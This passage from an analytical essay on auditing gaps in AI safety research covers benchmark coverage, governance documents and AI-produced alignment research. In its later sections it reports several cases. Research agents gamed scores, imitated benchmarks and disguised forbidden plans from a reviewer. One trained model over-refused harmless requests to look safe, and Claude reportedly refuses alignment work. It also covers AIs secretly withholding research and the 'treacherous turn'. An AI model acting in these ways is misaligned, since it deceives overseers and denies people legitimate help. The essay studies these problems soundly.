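where pₒ is the share of questions on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The best model scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, which is good agreement, and it labelled the full set.

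| Category in the code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
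| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The remaining 11 categories lie between these extremes. Of the 22 categories, 17 (77%) have at least one question, but only 12 (55%) have 100 or more.

The zeros reflect which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues included. They found 23 in the reports of five leading developers and kept five. Four of these test general knowledge, reasoning, common sense or resistance to popular misconceptions, and the fifth tests for social bias. They added a sixth, made up of very difficult academic questions. Benchmarks like these were unlikely to test whether a model can hide its actions from its supervisors.

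Prandi and colleagues found but left out SecureBio, a specialised biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. They say they excluded benchmarks with little direct relevance to safety, such as tests of coding and mathematics, but that reason hardly applies to SecureBio. Adding even 200 relevant questions would have raised the count for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from 17 to 217. The category's share of all the questions would still have been only about 0.1%, so such shares are a poor measure of coverage when one general benchmark supplies 115,700 questions.

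Researchers had also published tests in some of the empty categories. Delaney and colleagues list in their bibliography a 2024 study of whether AI agents could copy themselves to new computers. Strauss and colleagues cite a DeepMind study from the same year that tested models for self-proliferation. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests from outside organisations, often in confidence. There is good support for their narrower claim that the benchmarks developers commonly cite in public provide too little evidence to satisfy the code.

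The experts' check of the labels couldn't test the rarest categories. If 17 questions in 194,955 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, a sample of 597 will contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the experts probably never saw one. High agreement on common categories doesn't show that the model would recognise a question about evading oversight.

Some of the labels in the larger categories look wrong. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 difficult academic questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as tests of making things up. Prandi and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that this benchmark addresses future risks. But it is hard to see how three-quarters of a set of academic questions could test for harmful intentions, and the experts checked only 30 of the questions. Prandi and colleagues do spot a similar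 error elsewhere, where the model labelled thousands of text-only questions as tests of handling images and sound because they mentioned diagrams and other visual material.

The same difficulty affects their figure for the risk that people lose control of AI. They count 844 relevant questions, but 813 of these come from the category for misalignment with human values and only 31 from other categories. Most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories for philosophy exams.

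### Government documents and expert ratings

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with a measure of need, as the studies of health funding do. The team examined 684 US federal documents about AI, including proposed laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. They took 24 risk subdomains from the AI Risk Repository and added 14 sectors of the economy, such as healthcare and finance. A language model gave each document a score from 1 to 3 for each risk and sector. A score of 3 required clear governance measures, not just a passing mention.

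For need, they used a survey in which 272 experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. For one risk and one sector, the mismatch is

(v − 1) / 4 − s

where v is the experts' average rating and s is the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75. If 30% of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the mismatch is 0.45.

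Finance and healthcare came out as highly vulnerable but received much less attention than public administration and national security. Few documents mentioned environmental harm or risks from interacting AI systems, and those that did usually gave little detail.

The size of the mismatch has no direct meaning, because a document share and a vulnerability rating are different kinds of quantity. Nearly every mismatch is positive because experts gave most sectors medium or high ratings, and few sectors appear in even half of the documents on a risk. Hung and colleagues therefore use their scores only to rank sectors.

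The sector ranking also has a flaw. Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared mismatches. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a sector with a mismatch of −0.4 on every risk, which means too much attention, would score the same as a sector with +0.4 on every risk. This probably has little effect because most mismatches are positive, but a high score alone doesn't prove neglect.

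A second version of the score accounts for depth by replacing s with √(s × d), where d rises from 0.1 to 1 as more of the documents treat the subject in detail. In the example above, if none of the documents went into detail, the mismatch would rise from 0.45 to about 0.58. This version can at least distinguish a law with detailed rules from one that only names a risk.

The collection leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Banks and hospitals operate under strict rules, many of which predate current AI systems, so a lack of documents about AI in these sectors doesn't mean that nobody regulates AI there. Hung and colleagues make this point themselves.

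Hung and colleagues chose their language model by comparing several with human reviewers on six documents. A rare category may not have come up in any of the six, so the model could mislabel it throughout without anyone noticing. It might, for instance, confuse the rights of people affected by AI with the rights of AI systems. They did rerun their comparison without the subdomain on AI welfare and rights, to see how much it affected the results.

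### Two fields with different lists

An audit can also check one field's coverage against another field's topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared AI safety with AI ethics, which has mostly studied harms such as discrimination by automated systems. They collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, built a scheme of risks and remedies for each field, and classified every paper under both schemes.

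Safety papers hardly ever discussed the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, the use of algorithms to manage workers, or methods that involve the affected people in designing a system. Ethics papers hardly ever discussed attackers who tamper with the reward signals that AI agents learn from, or agents that collude. Like the surveys of patients, these comparisons can't reveal a question that both groups ignore.

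One person did the sorting, reading only titles and abstracts, and nobody independently checked the result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a line of research that tries to bring social science into AI safety. Including it might have made the two fields look less separate.

In another part of the study, a language model read the full papers and rated how far each engaged with the other field. It judged that 95.4% did not engage in any depth. At first the model and the researchers agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.48 for one scale and 0.38 for the other. The researchers then reread the cases where they differed and changed their scores when the model's reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The final scores may be more accurate, but the agreement is no longer an independent test of the model's ratings.

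AI security research is similarly divided between attack and defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The ratio varied widely with the subject of the review, and a different choice of reviews could have reversed the overall result. A review of one kind of attack cited 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers, while reviews of defensive methods cited more defence papers. Zhang adds that companies rarely publish their defences, so the public record may exaggerate the shortage of defence research.

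### What the audits have in common

| Audit | Source of the categories | What the audit examined | Allowance for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Earlier agendas and experts | 80 papers from three companies | None |
| Strauss and colleagues | Their own eight categories and keyword lists | 9,439 papers from companies and universities | Citations, in some results |
| *Methodology* | The editors' agendas and Dalrymple's problems | About 800 selected links | None |
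| Prandi and colleagues | The EU code of practice | 194,955 questions in six benchmarks | None |
| Hung and colleagues | The AI Risk Repository and standard economic sectors | 684 US federal documents | Level of detail |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | The papers of both fields | 3,555 papers | None |
| Zhang | Attack or defence | 1,162 papers cited in reviews | None |

None of these audits fully measures coverage, because none assesses whether the individual studies are sound. Citation counts are a poor substitute for that assessment because they largely reflect popularity. Zhang suggests that sorting studies by quality could change the results for AI security, where researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions but expect a defence to work against every attack.

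Unpublished company work is missing from all the audits of research and benchmarks, and the problem may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they mention reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. An outside auditor can't tell whether a company has stopped studying a subject or only stopped publishing on it.

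The audits are also less independent than their number suggests. Strauss and colleagues took some of their company papers from Delaney and colleagues' data, and the experts in Hung and colleagues' survey rated the same 24 risks that the language model searched for. Agreement between the audits on a gap therefore partly reflects this shared material.

In nearly every case, the category existed before the audit found it neglected. Delaney and colleagues took the categories of control and multi-agent safety from work outside the companies. The European code already listed evading human oversight when Prandi and colleagues looked for questions about it. People had sued over copyright before Strauss and colleagues counted papers on it, and the AI Risk Repository already contained the risks that Hung and colleagues found federal documents seldom mention. The audits were still useful because they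 showed how little work a particular collection contained on these subjects.

The Shallow Review also tried to derive categories from the papers themselves. Its editors asked an AI system to revise their scheme to fit the literature, and they tried automatic clustering, which groups similar texts without a preset list of categories. They judged both results poor and continued by hand.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the 163 papers that engaged most with the other field or combined the two fields' ideas, and build a list of themes as it went. From this they proposed studying how safeguards designed for one purpose interfere with those designed for another, which neither field does systematically. For example, methods that make a model less likely to produce toxic language can make it treat marginalised groups less fairly, and it is harder to make a model both robust and private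 than to achieve either alone. The proposal is good, but both examples came from 2021 papers that had already described these conflicts.

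## Auditing a body of AI-produced alignment research

### What there is to audit

The audits so far have examined research by people, but AI agents now also produce large amounts of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to work on ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, picked a training method and described it in a short paper. It then trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and started on its next idea. The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with its own paper. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour.

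People chose the ten failures. The team wanted concerns that were "widely studied" and that a model in public use could plausibly show. They settled on:

- sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (harmful requests in a disguise that gets past a model's safeguards)
- prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
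- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the team also needed three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise and another set of questions for the final test. They inspected about 25 examples from every benchmark by hand and dropped any benchmark on which the small model already scored very high or close to zero.

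These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they admit only failures already studied well enough to have several good tests. The study fully covers its own list, since the agents found improvements for all ten failures, but this does not show anything about failures off the list. The title of a later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the result better. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, and that the team did not measure political bias. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an earlier agent had worked on political bias, so whether that row is empty depends on which studies an auditor collects.

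A second list from the same team gives a rough idea of how many failures the ten rows leave out. In week-long runs on two larger models, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, including self-harm, emotional reliance and risks to children. Only sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty appear on both lists, so the overlap formula gives 10 × 10 / 3, or about 33 failures in total. If we also match hallucination with misinformation, and jailbreaks with help for harmful projects, it gives 20. The lists' different purposes push the estimate up, but having the same team write both pushes it down. Neither figure is reliable, but both are well above ten.

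The agents also tended to settle on one way of fixing each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking 95% used one family of techniques. To measure this narrowing, Chen and colleagues divided the possible methods for each failure into seven to ten families and calculated

Evenness = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

where pᵢ is the share of methods in family *i* and k is the number of families. Evenness is 1 when agents use every family equally and 0 when they use only one. It stayed near 0.5, which with eight families is like dividing the methods equally among about three. This fits the finding that AI agents' ideas cover a narrower range than human papers. It describes the variety of answers, however, because the agents had no say in the questions.

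Other published work is similar. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents work on a single problem set by people, which was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. A forum post, *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively*, presents a collection of AI-generated alignment papers with automated review scores, and suggests that voters pick the best papers for revision. Like the first health agency's reviewers, these voters would judge one study at a time.

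Nobody seems to have published an audit of what AI-produced alignment research leaves out. This isn't surprising, since most of that research dates from 2026. A company could also have run such an audit without publishing it.

### Where the rows could come from

An auditor of this research would have a large advantage over auditors of human research, because the agents' logs record every attempt, including the failures, and not just what somebody decided to publish. The logs belong to the developer, though, so an outsider would need permission to see them.

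The auditor then has to choose the rows. The easiest source is existing research agendas, such as the 11 approaches in the 2024 map of company research. Combining agendas by people who have little in common would give a longer list, and the overlap between them would give a rough idea of how much is still missing. But the agents read this literature too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, four other agents surveyed earlier research before any experiments began. If a question is missing from the literature, the agents and the auditor will probably both miss it.

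A safety argument is a less obvious source of rows. A developer who claims that a model is safe has to make assumptions, and the auditor can turn each one into a row and look for studies that test it. For example, if a developer used the results of Chen and colleagues to argue that its next model will be largely free of serious alignment failures, the auditor could add a row for each assumption in that argument.

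| Assumption | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|
| The fixes work on tests that the agents never optimised | A separate test for each failure, with improvement on all ten |
| The fixes work in conversation | Simulated conversations of up to five turns, with improvement on almost every failure |
| The fixes work on larger models | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size |
| The fixes leave other abilities intact | Three benchmarks, which would miss a moderate decline |
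| The fixed model still answers harmless requests | No separate check in the ten main runs, but one in the runs on larger models |
| The fixes survive further training on other tasks | None |
| No other failure matters as much as these ten | None |

The fourth row shows why the auditor must also examine the quality of the evidence. The score for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The team's check passed these methods because it rejects a method only when the decline is clearly larger than chance, which at this sample size means more than about 11 to 13 points.

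Chen and colleagues mention both empty rows among their limitations, so they would learn nothing new from the table. It could still help a reader who has 1,601 papers on how to fix failures and none on whether the fixes last. Such rows also expose assumptions that many papers share. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, all based on the same theory of how agents behave. Those papers might fill several cells in a grid of research topics, but a grid of assumptions would have an empty row for the theory itself. However, someone has to state the assumption first, and people rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted.

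Incidents can supply rows that nobody thought of in advance. After the main runs, Chen and colleagues used a monitoring model to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. Others had written training data that imitated a benchmark, or had disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. An auditor could add a row for each kind of cheating and check whether anyone is studying how to prevent it.

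Like lawsuits, incidents provide evidence only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Minor incidents and near misses are therefore the most useful to collect.

### Sorting thousands of papers

A person could sort 1,601 papers by hand, but an auditor with 100,000 would need a language model. Even a model with a small error rate would misclassify enough papers to cause problems.

If the model wrongly puts 1% of unrelated papers into a particular cell, about 10 out of 1,000 papers will appear there even if none belongs. The chance that the cell stays empty is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100,000 papers, the cell would contain about 1,000. An auditor who looked for blank cells would find almost none, however many questions the agents had ignored.

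Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their standard correction works here too. Let p be the true share of papers that belong in the cell, s the share of those papers that the model finds, and f the share of other papers that it wrongly includes. The share it reports is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

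Suppose s is 90% and f is 1%. If the model puts 40 of the 1,000 papers in the cell, the corrected count is 1,000 × 0.03 / 0.89, or about 34 papers. If it puts 10 there, the corrected count is zero.

Small cells remain uncertain after the correction. The number of false labels varies by chance, so an empty cell will usually appear to contain between 4 and 16 papers. For a cell with 14 papers, the formula gives four or five real ones, but about one empty cell in seven would show 14 or more. The result also depends on knowing f. If the true rate were 0.5% rather than 1%, a cell with 10 papers would hold about six real ones. Checking 600 papers by hand would not reliably distinguish these rates, because the auditor would expect three errors at 0.5% and six at 1%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

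It's usually better for a person to read every paper in the smallest cells. This removes papers that the model wrongly put there, but it doesn't find papers that the model wrongly put elsewhere. To test for those missing papers, the auditor can add a few papers known to belong in the cell to the collection and check whether the model labels them correctly. This test matters most for rare subjects, which the model may never label correctly.

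A second labelling model helps if it makes different mistakes. Two models that each err independently 1% of the time would agree on a false label for only one paper in 10,000. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, they would agree on a false label for 50 in 10,000. Errors are also likely to be more common in rows close to a popular subject. For example, some papers on models that lie to users would be wrongly assigned to a row on models that deceive their trainers.

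### Judging what is in a cell

The auditor next has to decide which papers are adequate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a model for this. It uses yes-or-no questions with fixed rules, such as whether a paper cites an independent check of its main claim. Readers can answer these more consistently than they can judge whether a paper is good, and outsiders can check the answers. In a pilot on ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the share of papers across the field that cite one runs from 0% to 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and plans to use two coders and at least 30 papers in the full study.

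For AI-produced papers, the auditor should also ask how independent each check is. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor compared each paper with the agent's code and rejected the paper if the two differed. This check is stricter than most human papers get. But the monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the researching agents used, so it could share their blind spots.

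Even when every paper in a cell is adequate, a large number of them can be worth little. Suppose n studies each estimate the same quantity with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent studies would give σ² divided by their number, so the n studies are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 papers are worth 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3.2. A thousand papers would be worth 3.3, and no number of papers could ever be worth more than 1 / 0.3. Ten papers are already worth 2.7, so the next 40 add about half a paper. Ten papers that use an unrelated approach would add another 2.7.

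The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured the correlation between studies by AI agents. It could well be higher when nearly all the agents use one technique. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect high correlation: the agents share training data and learned parameters, the people who review their work share biases, and the studies share assumptions. They also warn that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two are correlated, which would make the formula overstate the evidence.

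Shared assumptions matter most when a developer has to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all assume a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all mislead if it were false, that chance is at least 5%.

The auditor can then report several numbers for each cell. The invented figures below are for a collection of 1,000 papers and use the error rates and correlation given above.

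| Row | Papers labelled | Corrected estimate | Adequate papers | Worth in independent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | 160 | 169 | 50 | 3.2 |
| Whether fixes survive further training | 40 | 34 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Deceiving the trainers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple count would show research in three rows, with four times as much in the first as in the second. After the corrections, the first two rows have nearly the same weight of evidence and the third has none. The report should also include the papers that fit no row, since these are the best sign that the list is too short.

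### When the audited model draws the map

Letting the research agents write the rows could hide the most important gaps, even though they know the papers best. If they take the rows from their own papers, every row will contain at least one paper and coverage will be 100%. If the auditor asks them to list open questions, they will probably leave out the same questions that their research left out. Chen and colleagues measured evenness by sorting the work of Claude Opus 4.8 into families of methods that the same model had defined. This probably did little harm, because the model took the families from a literature review and they described only methods, not questions.

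A different problem arises if a developer rewards agents for a good audit result. The agents would then have an incentive to write the cheapest paper that earns each label. The week-long runs on larger models show both what such a reward can achieve and how it can go wrong. The score in those runs was

(number of harms reduced / 10) × (geometric mean of the reductions)

where each reduction is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, and the mean covers only the harms that the method reduced. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two harms and none on the other eight would score 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A method that achieved 20% on all ten would score 0.2. The rule favours breadth, and the agents responded to it. In the run on the smaller of the two models, 116 of 340 submissions reduced all ten harms.

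However, the submission with the highest score in that run, 48 out of 100, came from a model that had learned to refuse harmless requests. The best acceptable submission scored 22. The team had expected some models to do this, because refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and had added a check for it. That check accounted for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. If nobody had thought to add it, the less useful model would have won.

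An auditor could protect against this by keeping some rows secret, much as Chen and colleagues hid one test for each failure from the agents. A secret row stops being useful once the auditor publishes the results, so the auditor would need to keep adding new ones.

Some gaps could come from the agents' own behaviour. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers and deliberately withhold good research. Such a system might do little work on how to detect systems like itself, and that cell would look like any other thin cell. Africa, in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), describes a more ordinary cause: Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research, which he takes as some evidence of blind spots that researchers would not notice. An auditor can look for this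 directly by counting refusals in the logs by subject.

### Whether anyone can judge what is missing

Bowkis and colleagues include judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the tasks that people supervise badly. The best argument for this view is that an omission produces no feedback. A later experiment may contradict a wrong result, but an experiment that nobody ran has no result to contradict. In physics, other researchers have decades to notice an error. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible medium, and it took new experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

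Training could make the problem worse. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. The same should apply to omissions. Agents would learn to fill the gaps that reviewers ask about, and the research would look more complete even though the gaps reviewers don't know about hadn't changed.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks some kinds of research are much easier to evaluate than others. Tasks with a number to improve are the easiest. Ordinary science is harder, because researchers must ask whether a result is interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, is the hardest, because people can do little except think about it. He classes much alignment research as ordinary science, which he notes people have a good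 record of judging.

An audit includes all three kinds of work. The auditor can measure the accuracy of the labels, judging a single study is ordinary science, and writing the rows is mostly conceptual. Carlsmith thinks progress on the easier parts helps with the harder ones, because agents that do good empirical work can run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate research. They could, for instance, test thousands of ways of generating rows on fields whose history is known. This is the strongest reason to think that the supervision problem might shrink. However, it assumes that a process that works on past questions also works on new ones, and Carlsmith thinks researchers still have to study that kind of generalisation.

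Africa divides research differently, by how easily AI can take it over. He expects AI to automate most well-specified technical work on alignment within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. The remaining work is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions matter. He expects AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at turning worries into questions within 18 months, without replacing their judgement. He admits that his evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from conversations with researchers and from his team's experience, in which they had not yet found the right precise questions for three of five research agendas.

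Wen and colleagues seem to disagree with Africa, since they write that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. But a long list of promising directions can still lack the precise questions Africa wants, or the ones that matter most. Chen and colleagues' evidence against him looks stronger. They ran 30 searches that each started from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. However, those ideas were proposals for fixing a failure that the team had already chosen and could already measure, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can decide which failures deserve attention.

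Currently, that decision often means writing a new benchmark. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, thinks that benchmark design is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and that AI could automate the rest without automating benchmark design. If so, research by agents will concentrate where benchmarks exist, as research on genes concentrated where the tools were good. An auditor could test this by checking how well the existence of a benchmark for a row predicts the number of papers in that row.

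### Two omissions in hindsight

The 2024 map of company research had a category for multi-agent safety with no papers in it, and predicted that companies would have little reason to fill it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated during the attack, which is the sort of behaviour that multi-agent safety research tries to anticipate.

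The map deserves some credit for drawing attention to a neglected subject two years before a serious incident, but others had already thought of the question. The row was also so broad that a study of how AI trading systems might collude on prices would have filled it without revealing much about agents in a hacking test. And we remember this row because of the incident. The map marked several other approaches as neglected, and a fair assessment would have to count the ones that never led to trouble.

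An older agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), listed five problems: unwanted side effects, reward hacking, supervising tasks that are impractical to check often, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar situations. None of them covers a model that behaves well during training so that its trainers won't change it. The closest is a remark, in the discussion of reward hacking, that a capable agent might recognise a trap and avoid it. An auditor who correctly compared the research of 2016 with these five problems could still have missed this gap. The subject has since become central, and Navaie cites research from 2019 and 2024 on models that hide their real goals from the people who train or test them.

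The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described this idea by 2016. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called it the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist. An auditor who had compared the five problems with a list by Bostrom would have found the missing row. One group had therefore left out a problem that was familiar to another, much as researchers seldom measured the fatigue that patients with arthritis knew about.

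Broad labels could still hide the question today. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tried more than 150 methods against deception, so a row labelled "deception" would look very full. The team defined deception as a model stating something it knows to be false when under pressure. They point out that even lying on instruction is a different problem, and that a fix for one may not work for the other. A model misleading its trainers about its goals differs even more from the behavior they studied.

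Neither case shows a method finding a question that nobody had posed. We picked these two cases because we know how they turned out, so they can't establish how often an audit would succeed. A deliberate experiment could measure that.

### Hiding a problem to see whether the audit finds it

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People can test the process behind an audit by hiding a question from it and checking whether it finds that question, even though they can't check directly whether the audit has found every missing question.

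The experimenters would choose a problem that the field now recognises, such as models that deceive their trainers. They would delete its row from every list the auditor will use and remove the papers about it from the collection. They would then run the whole audit, including the search for assumptions and incidents, the overlap estimates and any questions a language model proposes. Judges who don't know which problem is missing would then compare the auditor's proposed rows with a set of problem descriptions that includes the missing problem.

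The 2024 map shows that a test of an auditor depends heavily on what the experimenters remove. If they hid a row but left its papers in the collection, those papers would fit no remaining row, which would give the auditor a clue. Multi-agent safety and control had no papers, so hiding either row would leave no such clue. The auditor could recover the hidden row only from other agendas, a safety argument or an incident. A search for papers that don't fit therefore works worst for the most neglected questions, and experimenters who leave the papers in would overstate how well the audit works.

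The auditor must also be limited to perhaps 20 proposals, because a language model allowed 10,000 could recover almost any hidden problem by accident. The judges should rate the other proposals too, since a process that finds the hidden problem and 19 pointless ones is less useful than one that also finds several good questions.

What a model remembers from training is the hardest thing to control. A language model that has read thousands of papers on deceptive models will propose the subject even if the experimenters remove every such paper from the collection. One solution is to use an older model whose training data ended before the problem became known, although older models are weaker. For similar reasons, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that was finished after their training data ends. Chen and colleagues propose something close to a blind test. They would train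 a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems, using only what developers knew about earlier generations, and then compare the predictions with what happened.

A developer could also run the test by hiding a problem it has found but not published. A model that hadn't seen the developer's records couldn't recall the problem from memory, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of the test.

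Testing an audit on one hidden problem would provide very little evidence. If the audit recovered 5 of 20, its estimated success rate would be 25%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 47%. If it recovered none of the 20, the range would be 0% to about 16%. Alignment is a young field and may not have many more than 20 suitable problems, so experimenters might need to practise on medicine or genetics, which have longer records.

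Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to catch them. To test coverage, the first team would instead delete a whole line of research and every reference to it in the remaining papers. Nobody seems to have published either version.

A blind test, like the back-dated tests of literature searches, can use only problems that somebody eventually noticed, and these may be easier to find than the rest. A high score could therefore overstate how well the audit finds questions that nobody has noticed yet. A low score would be easier to interpret, because an audit that misses most known problems is unlikely to do better on unknown ones.
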